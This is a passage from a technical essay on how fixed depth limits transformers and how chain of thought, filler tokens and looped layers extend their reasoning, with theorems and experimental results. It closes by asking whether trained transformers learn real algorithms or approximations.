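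With this method, the number of rounds still grows with the list, so a fixed number of layers will eventually be too few. Some similar problems have a shortcut. If each instruction turns a dial with seven positions, only the total matters, and a constant-depth circuit can add up the turns and take the remainder after dividing by seven. Nobody knows a shortcut like this for shuffles of five objects. The order of the instructions matters, and mathematicians cannot break these shuffles into separate counting steps, as they can with four objects or fewer.

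In 1986 David Barrington proved that the shuffling problem is $\mathsf{NC}^1$-complete, so a constant-depth solution would give constant-depth solutions to everything in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem in one pass for lists of every length.

Li and colleagues trained transformers on this task with a large supply of fresh examples. Without intermediate steps, the models' accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five.

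### How far 96 layers go

Real models have a limited window, so what matters in practice is how long a list a given number of layers can handle. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) answer this in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* for all regular languages. These are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once from left to right. Shuffling is one of them, with 120 states for the 120 possible orders. For any regular language, they prove that some transformer can handle every input up to length $n$ with

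$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Their construction combines neighbouring pieces in rounds, as in the example above.

If each instruction takes one token, a list that fills GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens needs $4 \times 11 + 5 = 49$ layers. GPT-3 has 96, which by the same formula would be enough for more than three million tokens, so for this kind of problem the limit on a single pass is far above the length of its window. The calculation assumes an idealised form of attention, and it shows only that suitable weights exist in a network of that depth, which may differ from GPT-3 in other ways.

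Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds such weights. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of shuffles, using the 60 shuffles that consist of an even number of swaps. For each size, they took the best of several training runs and recorded the longest sequence on which the model was at least 95% accurate. The results closely followed the line

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

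where $d$ is the number of layers ($r^2 = 0.93$). Doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers, compared with four in the construction. By this line, 24 layers can handle roughly 300 shuffles. Making the network wider helped much less. With six layers, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. These models learned nothing else and saw the correct running result at every position during training, so a general language model with the same number of layers would probably manage less.

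A looped transformer can extend this to inputs of any length by repeating its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that if the number of repetitions grows logarithmically with input length, one fixed set of weights can recognise any regular language. It can also decide whether a path connects two points in a network, an important component of many reasoning problems. In their construction, a standard transformer solves the path problem for a network of $n$ points in $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers, or 38 layers for 1,000 points. But it also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, or a billion for 1,000 points.

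Some problems in $\mathsf{P}$, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, seem to require a long series of dependent steps. A depth that grows like $\log n$ is not enough for them unless every problem in $\mathsf{P}$ can be solved very quickly in parallel, which few theorists expect.

### Writing down each running product

The shuffling problem becomes easy if the model can write out each intermediate row, such as BCDEA and then CBDEA. Each new row depends only on the previous row and the next instruction, and finding and combining these takes the same few layers every time. Each written row goes back in at the first layer, so the number of dependent steps can grow with the list of instructions. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

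In their experiments, transformers with only a few layers solved the shuffling task when they could use the running products. The products might have helped only by adding information during training, so the researchers also trained models to predict them at each position but not reread them. These models did better than those trained only on the final answer but still couldn't solve the task well, so the first models' success depended on rereading the products.

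How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input length, $n$. Most of the following results come from Li and colleagues and from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023).

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
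| About $n$ | Every regular language, including the shuffles |
| Up to a polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$ |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

A chain of about $\log n$ steps adds so little because a circuit can try every possible chain in parallel and keep the one that the model would have written. For an input of a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20. If the model had only two tokens to choose from, there would be about a million chains of that length. With GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the number of chains is

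$$50{,}257^{\log_2 n} \approx n^{15.6}$$

This is still a polynomial, so the theorem holds, but nobody could build a circuit of that size. The result describes how difficulty grows with length, so 20 written steps could still be very useful to a real model.

Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate polynomially many steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes one token for each step, recording what the machine did. It works out which symbol the machine reads next by using attention to add up the head's past movements, which gives the head's position, and then to retrieve the symbol the head wrote when it was last there. The same weights work for inputs of every length.

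Li and colleagues use a simpler construction that imitates a circuit, with one token per gate. Attention retrieves the values of the gate's two inputs, and the feed-forward part computes the gate's output. But the position vectors encode the circuit and can differ for every input length. This gives the transformer some power that no single program has, so Merrill and Sabharwal's result is more realistic.

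Merrill and Sabharwal's construction has its own idealisations. It slightly modifies the normalisation step, masks the current position, and assumes that attention goes entirely to the best-matching positions, split equally if they tie. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes the last assumption less of a concern by proving that such constructions can still work with ordinary softmax and rounded activations if the queries and keys are scaled up enough. However, the version with the simplest proof computes the attention weights without rounding.

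A more practical problem is the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for finding whether two points are connected takes a number of steps proportional to $n^2$, which is on the order of 100 million forward passes for an input of 10,000 tokens. They acknowledge that running a large model for polynomially many passes is probably intractable. Still, $\mathsf{P}$ is also the usual theoretical standard for what an ordinary computer can do efficiently, so with enough written steps, a transformer's disadvantage is in speed and memory.

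### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can use the same number of tokens for one long chain of thought or for many short ones whose answers are put to a vote. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on a path-finding problem. The model receives a list of connections between points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must decide which destination can be reached from the start.

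They prove that a single chain of polynomial length can solve this problem. But if $\mathsf{TC}^0$ does not contain all of $\mathsf{L}$, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin toss. A constant-depth circuit can count the votes, so the short chains and the vote together still fit within $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

Mirtaheri and colleagues obtained an exponential gap with a simplified model of reasoning in which each step reveals the neighbours of one point. Their route has $d$ junctions, and two paths lead from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other. Nothing at the junction shows which path is shorter. A chain just long enough for the shortest route succeeds only if it takes the shorter path at every junction, which has a probability of $2^{-d}$, or about one in a million for 20 junctions. A chain long enough to take the longer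 path every time always reaches the end. If the chains are too short, the number needed for a majority vote grows exponentially with $d$.

This exponential gap has been proved for the simplified model, but the argument that transformers behave the same way is informal. Experiments showed a similar pattern in both a small transformer trained on the task and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. At some lengths, when the chains were made slightly shorter, the researchers needed many more of them to reach the same accuracy. For problems of this kind, running many copies of a model in parallel is therefore a poor substitute for giving one copy a longer chain.

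### What gets from one pass to the next

The proofs about chain of thought use tokens as memory. With GPT-3's vocabulary, a token carries at most $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits. At 16 bits each, the 12,288 numbers in the vector that produces it take up 196,608 bits, about 12,600 times as much. The network probably uses only a small part of that capacity, so the ratio overstates how much information is lost.

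Whether the loss matters depends on the problem. In the shuffling task, the current row is one of 120 possibilities, which takes only 6.9 bits to record, so a single token could carry it if the vocabulary had a token for each row. But a model halfway through comparing ten explanations, each with its own strengths and gaps, would need many tokens to record its progress, and it would have to choose what to write before it is clear which details will matter.

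The key-value cache lets later passes use more than the written tokens, but each layer can still use only results from the layers below it. Any path through the cache therefore goes up one layer at a time, so in GPT-3 it passes through at most 96 layers, however long the text.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

This restriction allowed Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, to prove a limit on GPT-style transformers without assuming anything about $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Their task is a series of $L$ lookups in tables given in the prompt. The result of each lookup determines where to look in the next table:

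$$i_1 = f_1(i_0), \qquad i_2 = f_2(w_1, i_1), \qquad \ldots, \qquad i_L = f_L(w_{L-1}, i_{L-1})$$

The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, starting with $f_L$, which is needed last, and ends with the query values $w_1, \ldots, w_{L-1}$. The mask prevents the positions that hold $f_L$ from receiving any information about the later tables and query values, so the relevant entry of $f_L$ can't be computed there in advance. The later positions have to compute the chain of lookups.

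Chen and colleagues prove that a small transformer with $L+1$ layers can solve this task, but one with $L$ layers needs a width that grows as a power of the prompt's length. A small single-layer transformer can also solve it if it writes down the result of each lookup. This was the first proof, without relying on an unproved conjecture, that chain of thought makes a transformer more powerful. A transformer without the mask would need only about $\log L$ layers, so part of the difficulty comes from reading in one direction.

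The proof has no direct consequences for models of realistic size. For $L$ layers, it applies only if

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ the width of each head, $p$ the number of bits of precision and $n$ the length of the prompt. In GPT-3, $H$ times $d$ is 12,288. Even if a model of that width had only one layer, the prompt would need more than $12{,}288^{16}$ tokens, or about $10^{65}$. With 96 layers, the exponent on the right falls to $2^{-384}$. Chen and colleagues have therefore shown that a limit exists, but it is irrelevant to any prompt that GPT-3 could receive.

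### How much of Byrnes's ceiling remains

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Byrnes claimed that there is a limit on what one pass can do, but he thought 96 layers were enough for "quite a lot of sequential processing". The theorems support the claim of a limit, but they also show that the limit depends on whether the work can be done in parallel. Byrnes gives the example of a gadget that takes 500 insights to invent. If those insights could be combined like shuffles, a transformer would need only 41 layers by Merrill and Sabharwal's formula.

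But Byrnes thought the insights were "probably not particularly parallelizable". With shuffles, a network can combine the third and fourth instructions before computing the result of the first two. If an inventor can't formulate the fourth insight without the third, the insights can't be combined in advance, and 500 of them would need at least 500 sequential steps, which is too many for one pass through 96 layers. No theorem shows whether inventing a gadget is sequential in this way.

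In principle, the limit set by fixed depth does not apply to a model that writes and rereads text. Byrnes's remark that a transformer can only ever get the first 100 milliseconds of a search is therefore wrong about such a model. His reply, that a model might use 30 of its layers to recover an idea from its notes, is harder to assess with these proofs. Their constructions need only a few layers for each step because the notes consist of symbols with fixed meanings, such as the current row or the value of a gate. Experiments are needed to find out whether written notes can carry a new concept.

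Proofs that a transformer can solve a problem also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting such results to trained models as a central challenge for the field. In the shuffling experiments, the researchers knew the correct intermediate steps and could train on them. Nobody can supply those steps for an unsolved research problem, so the model has to discover a useful chain of thought itself. There is some small-scale evidence that this can happen. When Mirtaheri and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train transformers on their path-finding task, the models gradually began to write longer chains.

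## How much reasoning models do without writing it down

The theorems on depth imply that a network with dozens of layers has room for many reasoning steps in a single forward pass. Researchers can test how many steps a trained model performs by making it answer immediately. They switch off its reasoning mode or cap its output at a few tokens, and they often supply the word "Answer:" so that the model can only continue with the answer. A long number takes several tokens, so the answer sometimes requires more than one pass, but the model has almost no room to write out intermediate steps.

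### Combining two facts

A model can answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" without writing out any steps by identifying John Lennon in its lower layers and then looking up his wife, Yoko Ono, in higher ones. But many texts mention the song and Yoko Ono together, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that the model took both steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

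In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 pairs of facts about fictional people, such as whom Russ married and where his wife was born. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers then tested the models on the other 243 pairs. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

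This result casts some doubt on Byrnes's idea that a model could build on an insight more easily if the insight moved from its notes into its weights. Fine-tuning had put both facts into the models' weights, but the models still needed written steps to combine them.

The models could, however, combine two invented facts that appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They also often succeeded when one of the facts came from pretraining. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, for example, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Transformers can therefore combine two facts without writing anything down, but whether they succeed depends on how they learned the facts.

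### Facts in the wrong layers

If the model identifies Lennon in layer 20 but looks up his wife in layer 10, it identifies him too late for the lookup. Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this in Llama 3 by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only the higher layers on the second, but it didn't help. They also noted that if the order were the only problem and facts were spread evenly over the layers, the models should have got about half the answers right.

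Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. It learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had served as the second step in training questions. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

The researchers traced the difference to the upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, it has found the answer by about layer 5, and the remaining layers only convert it into an output. That conversion is so simple that a single matrix reproduces it almost perfectly. In a two-step question, the upper layers must use the result of the first lookup to do a second, which is harder. They had never learned to do this for facts that appeared in training only on their own. When Zhang and colleagues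 trained the upper layers on those facts as internal vectors, without any two-step questions, the model did much better. This may also explain why the layer-by-layer training of Llama 3 failed, since its upper layers still learned the second facts from ordinary questions.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same dependence on training appears in ordinary English. The researchers wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, gave each person a friend and an enemy, and trained small GPT-2 models on the text. Trained on the biographies alone, a model scored 97% on single facts and about 1% on questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. The researchers then added sentences that combined two facts, but only for some of the people. Accuracy on new questions about those people rose to as much as 76%,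 or 78% with a Llama-style design. For everyone else it stayed at 1% or 2% under all nine ways of writing the extra sentences.

Sentences that named the friend did not help by themselves, probably because they let the model learn each link separately. The model had to see sentences that left out the friend's name. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at chance in every case, though the added text never went beyond two steps. Increasing the model from 124 million to 774 million weights made no difference to the baseline, but even the larger size is tiny by current standards.

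Larger models do better on real facts, possibly because famous people and places appear in many combinations in pretraining text. In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested frontier models on questions about such facts. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 18% of his three-step questions right when it answered immediately, and 34% when 300 counting tokens stood between the question and the answer. These results show some unwritten reasoning over three steps, but even with the counting tokens the model failed on about two-thirds of the questions.

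### Arithmetic without working

Arithmetic is a useful test because researchers can generate new problems that no model has memorised. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers and on nested calculations with five to seven operations, a task Greenblatt introduced in 2025. Each prompt contained ten solved examples. In a second condition, they put a fixed sequence of counting tokens, from 1 to 100, before each answer.

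| Model | Nested arithmetic, at once | With counting | Multiplication, at once | With counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
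| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

The asterisks mark models whose providers don't let users write the beginning of the answer. Baherwani and colleagues warn that this may have affected which answers they could count, and that they couldn't control how each provider ran its model. The jump from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is therefore not a reliable measure of progress. But if GPT-5.5 did no hidden working, a deployed model can do seven nested operations while answering immediately.

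Multiplication doesn't need more depth for longer numbers, so a low multiplication score is weak evidence about serial depth. Nested operations do depend on each other, but seven of them should fit into dozens of layers if the model learns suitable weights. Scores vary widely between models of broadly similar depth, which suggests that training matters more than the layer count for problems of this size.

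### What a row of dots can do

The counting tokens in these experiments are filler, tokens that are the same for every question and so contain no information about the answer. In 2023, commercial models gained nothing from dots in place of written reasoning. Other researchers then showed that small transformers could learn to use filler if specially trained. But in Greenblatt's measurements, recent models benefited from both filler and prompts that repeated the problem, without any such training.

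The reason that filler can help at all is that the network runs every token through all its layers. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, so 100 dots add some 6,000 layer computations. The longest chain of dependent steps, however, hardly changes. For a model with $L$ layers and $m$ extra tokens, it is

$$\text{filler: } L \qquad\qquad \text{written reasoning: up to } (m+1)\,L$$

A written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom. A filler dot carries nothing back, because it is the same whatever the top layer computed. A repeated question has the same limit, because the user fixed its words in advance, but it gives the model a second set of positions at which to process the question, and these can attend to the whole first copy.

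Brauer and colleagues examined those positions in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with public weights. One of their questions was the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. Without filler, the last position has to retrieve both numbers and add them. With filler, the first number showed up at early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still there, so it had retrieved them but failed to add them.

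To check whether the model used this information, the researchers took the cached keys and values at the dots from one question and inserted them into another. For questions that add a retrieved fact to a given number, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

The largest improvement was on chains of equations, in which each value depends on the one before. DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. The chains were short enough to fit into the existing layers, so filler could have helped even if it adds only parallel work. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as without it, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This comparison, which Brauer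 and colleagues based on a visual summary of one task, fits the idea that filler gives a crowded computation more space without making it deeper.

Filler can do more than give a model extra space to compute. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-235B improved at multiplication even when they stopped the filler positions from receiving any information about the question. The model can't have used those positions to work on the problem, so the filler must have changed the later computation in some other way. The kind of filler also matters. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, often because the model stopped giving short answers. Training Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler, whether by reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, gave no lasting benefit.

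### When written steps help

If the problem is a lack of serial steps, written reasoning should help most on problems with many dependent steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested this with three models from 2024 that have no built-in reasoning mode. For most tasks, the models either answered directly, within 32 or 64 tokens, or wrote up to 2,048 tokens before answering.

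| Benchmark | Change in accuracy from written reasoning |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | +54 to +68 points |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +55 to +68 points |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | +2 to +5 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science, unrelated to ARC-AGI) | 0 to +3 points |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | −29, +9 and +23 points |

Kurtulush describes the mathematics benchmarks as serial and the two sets of knowledge questions as parallel, but the study doesn't separate the two kinds cleanly. Complexity classes such as $\mathsf{TC}^0$ describe how the computation a problem needs grows with the length of the input, so they don't apply to a benchmark of short questions. When a second language model classified the questions, its agreement with the original labels was 0.29, where 1 is perfect and the target was 0.7. The models may also have seen many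 of the knowledge questions in training, and they scored between 69% and 95% on them without written steps, which left less room for written steps to improve the scores.

The comparison within GSM8K is more convincing, because all the questions are of one type. Qwen-2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, had these scores:

| Calculation steps | Answering at once | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
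| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more (14 questions) | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The advantage of written reasoning was about as large on a version of the benchmark with new names and numbers, so memorised answers don't explain it. But problems with more steps are also longer and have more quantities to track, and written reasoning gives a model more computation as well as more serial steps. A better test would use problems of equal length to compare the five-object shuffles, which seem to need more depth as they get longer, with turns of a dial, which don't.

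Filler provides part of the missing control, since it adds computation without recording any results. Baherwani and colleagues found that it helped much less than written reasoning on the same problems. Most of the benefit of a chain of thought in their tasks therefore seems to come from what the model writes rather than from the extra computation.

The evidence that written reasoning hurts is weak. It comes from one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on the programming task, where the "immediate" answers could be up to 256 tokens long because the model had to write a function. The test therefore compares writing code directly with explaining it first, and Kurtulush doesn't explain the drop. The study's breakdown of the programming results is also unreliable. For the 32-billion-weight model's immediate answers, the scores by depth imply an overall accuracy of about 16%, but the reported total is 62%.

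### Do models use the layers they have?

A 64-layer model that fails on four-step arithmetic is presumably using many of its layers for something else, or hardly using them. In Zhang and colleagues' eight-layer model, for example, the last few layers do little more than convert an already retrieved answer into output when the model recalls a single fact. Training on single facts does not require those layers to learn a second lookup.

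Large models do use their upper layers, though. In DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues found the sum of two retrieved numbers only in the last layers. On some problems the model runs out of layers, as in the two-step questions that Tirosh and colleagues cite, where it finished the first step too late to complete the second. A model can therefore have too few layers for a question in practice even when the same number could be enough with different weights.

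Adding layers helps, but by less and less. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that accuracy on several groups of tasks roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \log D + \beta$$

where $D$ is the number of layers a token passes through, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the type of task. Going from 24 layers to 48 then improves accuracy only as much as going from 4 to 8. A developer who wants more unwritten reasoning from an ordinary transformer has to pay for many new layers, each with its own weights.

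### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer gets more depth from the layers it already has. An input section first turns the tokens into vectors, and a block of layers processes them. Instead of sending the result to the output, the network feeds it back into the same block:

$$h_{r+1} = f(h_r), \qquad r = 0, 1, \ldots, R-1$$

Here $h_r$ is the set of vectors after $r$ loops, and $f$ is the block. After $R$ loops the network predicts a token as usual. A block of $k$ layers gives a depth of $kR$, but the model stores weights for only $k$ layers. Jonas Geiping and colleagues called this a recurrent-depth approach in 2025.

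Looping lets the network pass a whole vector from the top of the block back to the bottom, whereas written reasoning passes back only one token. It also helps when a fact is stored in layers the network has already passed by the time it needs that fact. On the first loop, the block can identify John Lennon, and on the second, the same layers can look up his wife. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making the top four layers of their model share weights with the bottom four. The model was still eight layers deep, with only four distinct layers, but it now generalised to the two-step questions it had previously failed. Since the depth hadn't changed, the improvement came from reusing the same layers, at least in this small model.

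Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, also trained models from scratch and found that recurrent-depth transformers could combine stored facts in ways that ordinary transformers struggled with. The trained models could use extra loops to answer questions that needed more steps than any in their training. But too many loops made the answers worse, which the researchers call overthinking, so users can't keep adding loops until a problem is solved.

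How efficient a looped model looks depends on whether it is compared with ordinary models by number of weights or by computation. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) claims that Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights match ordinary models of up to 12 billion on a wide range of benchmarks. Both Ouro models run their layers four times, and the family was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. For models with so few weights, this performance is a large gain. But four loops through 2.6 billion weights take roughly as much arithmetic as one pass through 10.4 billion. The larger Ouro model therefore uses about as much computation per token as the 12-billion-weight models it is said to match, and its main saving is in memory. The paper attributes the gain to better use of knowledge and reports no increase in how much the models could store.

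*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* compares adding depth by looping with adding new layers, using a four-layer block looped up to 12 times and ordinary models of matching depth. On a group of simple reasoning tasks, accuracy rose 1.19 times as fast with depth from looping as with depth from new layers. A layer takes about as much computation to run whether its weights are new or reused, so looping has a modest advantage at equal computation. This advantage is in the rate of improvement, so a looped model could still start from a lower score. Gülbahar and colleagues also found only a small gain from looping.

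A looped model with a fixed number of loops still has a fixed depth. If it always runs a four-layer block 12 times, the theorems apply to it as they do to any other 48-layer transformer. They stop applying only if the number of loops grows with the problem. The Ouro models take a step in this direction by learning how much depth to use, though four loops allow little variation.

Looping has begun to reach released models, including Inkling 2 Mini and, if the press reports are right, GPT-6 Astra.

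### A limit or a cost?

For systems that can write without limit, fixed depth mostly increases the amount of computation that reasoning takes. In Kurtulush's experiment, the models wrote an average of 558 tokens for the MATH problems with the fewest equations and 839 for those with the most, whereas a direct answer takes only a few. The extra tokens require extra passes through the model, which take time and electricity, so developers have a reason to try looping even if written reasoning could solve the same problems.

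Models are more limited when they reason without writing the steps down, but much of that limit comes from training. Models with the same number of layers can fail or succeed at a two-step question depending on which combinations they saw in training, or on whether their layers share weights. So although Byrnes's ceiling is real for a single pass, models often fail well before they reach it.

Writing out steps removes the limit set by fixed depth only where a model can put its intermediate results into words. Arithmetic and chains of facts are easy cases, since "77" or "John Lennon" records everything the next step needs. None of these experiments tests a model on an idea it can't yet express briefly, which was the case that worried Byrnes most.

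## Whether trained transformers learn real algorithms or approximations

Byrnes's third objection was that a transformer only imitates the processing that intelligence needs, and only "within the range covered by its training data". A network that answers its training problems correctly may have learned a procedure that works on any input, or a set of tricks that work only on inputs like those it was trained on. Either could score well on similar problems, so researchers change the problem until the two would give different answers, or look inside the network for the procedure's intermediate results. Both methods work best when the correct algorithm is known, so most of the evidence comes from small transformers, arithmetic and board games.

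### Gradient descent in one attention layer

In at least one simple case, the steps in a transformer's forward pass are a learning algorithm. In the comments on *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, a reader argued that GPT-3 learns from its prompt while processing it. Byrnes accepted this in a loose sense, but said of the steps in a forward pass, "It doesn't look like a learning algorithm."

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) studied linear regression. The prompt contains $N$ pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a hidden rule $y = wx$, and the network has to predict $y$ for a new input. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, would start from $w = 0$ and move $w$ in the direction that reduces the average squared error. With a learning rate $\eta$, one step gives

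$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad w_1 x_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\eta}{N}\, y_i\right)\left(x_i\, x_{\text{new}}\right)$$

An attention layer also computes the right-hand equation if its query is $x_{\text{new}}$, its keys are the $x_i$ and its values are the $y_i$ multiplied by $\eta/N$. This layer differs from a standard one only in omitting softmax, so the scores multiply the values directly.

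Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and $\eta$ is 0.3. The correct answer is 6. The scores are $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$, and the values are 0.3 and 0.6, so the layer outputs $0.3 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 6 = 4.5$. One step of gradient descent gives the same answer, because it sets $w$ to 1.5. The layer also subtracts $1.5x_i$ from each $y_i$, which leaves 0.5 for the first example and 1 for the second. A second layer does the same calculation with these remainders and adds 1.125, which brings the prediction to 5.625.

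This shows only that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on a constant supply of new rules, using ten-dimensional inputs with every component between −1 and 1. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a network using the average of the two sets of weights worked equally well. When the inputs went beyond the training range, the layer's errors grew just as those of gradient descent did. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) then proved that a single layer of this kind can't do better than one step of gradient descent on such problems.

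Errors outside the training range matter for Byrnes's argument, but they are not enough to show that a network is only imitating. A real algorithm can also fail outside the range its settings were chosen for. If the example inputs above were ten times larger and followed the same rule, one step with the same learning rate would set $w$ to 150 instead of 2.

The match with gradient descent becomes looser as the network gets more like a language model. Networks with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent and behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The agreement was worse with softmax. If $x$ and $y$ arrive as separate tokens, as they would in text, one layer has to combine them before another can take the gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their mechanism to explain only part of in-context learning. The mechanism also provides at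 most a few gradient steps, far fewer than the millions of updates that a system that keeps learning over time might make.

### Inferring a hidden cause

In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed a broader account, in which in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. They assumed that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as its subject and format, which influences all of its text. To predict the text well, a model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far. Worked examples in a prompt are then evidence about the concept, and the model averages over the possible concepts, as in the Bayesian argument about sample efficiency. If each example is ten times as probable under one concept as under another, three examples change the odds by a factor of 1,000.

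Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model's predictions from examples in a prompt approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows, even though a list of examples doesn't look like an ordinary document. Both transformers and LSTMs learned from examples on an artificial dataset, so attention isn't essential to this ability. But in this theory, the examples only select among concepts for which training has already prepared the model, so the theory supports real inference within that range and gives little evidence about ideas outside it.

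*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai and colleagues, 2024) looked for Bayesian inference inside a network. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the output of a source that moves between three hidden states and emits a token at each step. Someone who knew the source's rules but couldn't see its state would track the probability of each state, using Bayes' rule to update the probabilities after every token. Because the three probabilities add up to one, they can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For this source, the possible points form a fractal.

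The researchers worked out the fractal in advance, then looked for it in the activations after the last layer. A linear projection onto two dimensions closely reproduced it, although the network was trained only to predict the next token. This fits Byrnes's guess that transformers learn to approximate probabilistic inference, and the approximation was very good. However, the experiment used a single known source, and finding the probabilities in the activations doesn't show how the layers computed them or whether they would stay correct for a source with different rules.

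The regression example shows that the same computation can be exact by one standard and approximate by another. When the hidden rules are random and the data is noisy, the Bayesian answer is ridge regression, a version of least squares that favours small weights. A single attention layer can't compute this. The best it can do is take one step of gradient descent, which it computes exactly but which only approximates the Bayesian answer.

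### Arithmetic from many small rules

Language models seem to do arithmetic in a much less orderly way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) traced which parts of several open models affected their answers to simple sums, then examined individual neurons. Many of these neurons followed a narrow rule, raising the scores of certain answers when the numbers in the question fit a certain pattern. One neuron in layer 30, for example, favoured results between 4 and 6.

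Several weak rules can together give an exact answer, even if none of them adds a column or carries a digit. For 47 + 38, one neuron might raise the probability of answers in the eighties, and another might raise the probability of answers that end in 5. Only 85 fits both.

To test whether the models worked this way, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum. This damaged the answers more than switching off the same number of other important neurons, which is consistent with the model combining many separate rules. A general addition procedure would use the same few operations for every sum. The researchers called the collection of rules a "bag of heuristics" and found that it was already the main source of correct answers early in training.

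A large enough collection of rules, each covering a range of answers, can be very accurate, so the method GPT-5.5 uses can't be determined from its near-perfect scores on four-digit multiplication. The difference should appear with longer numbers, because column addition works for any length, while a new range of answers needs new rules.

### Shortcuts that depend on familiar statistics

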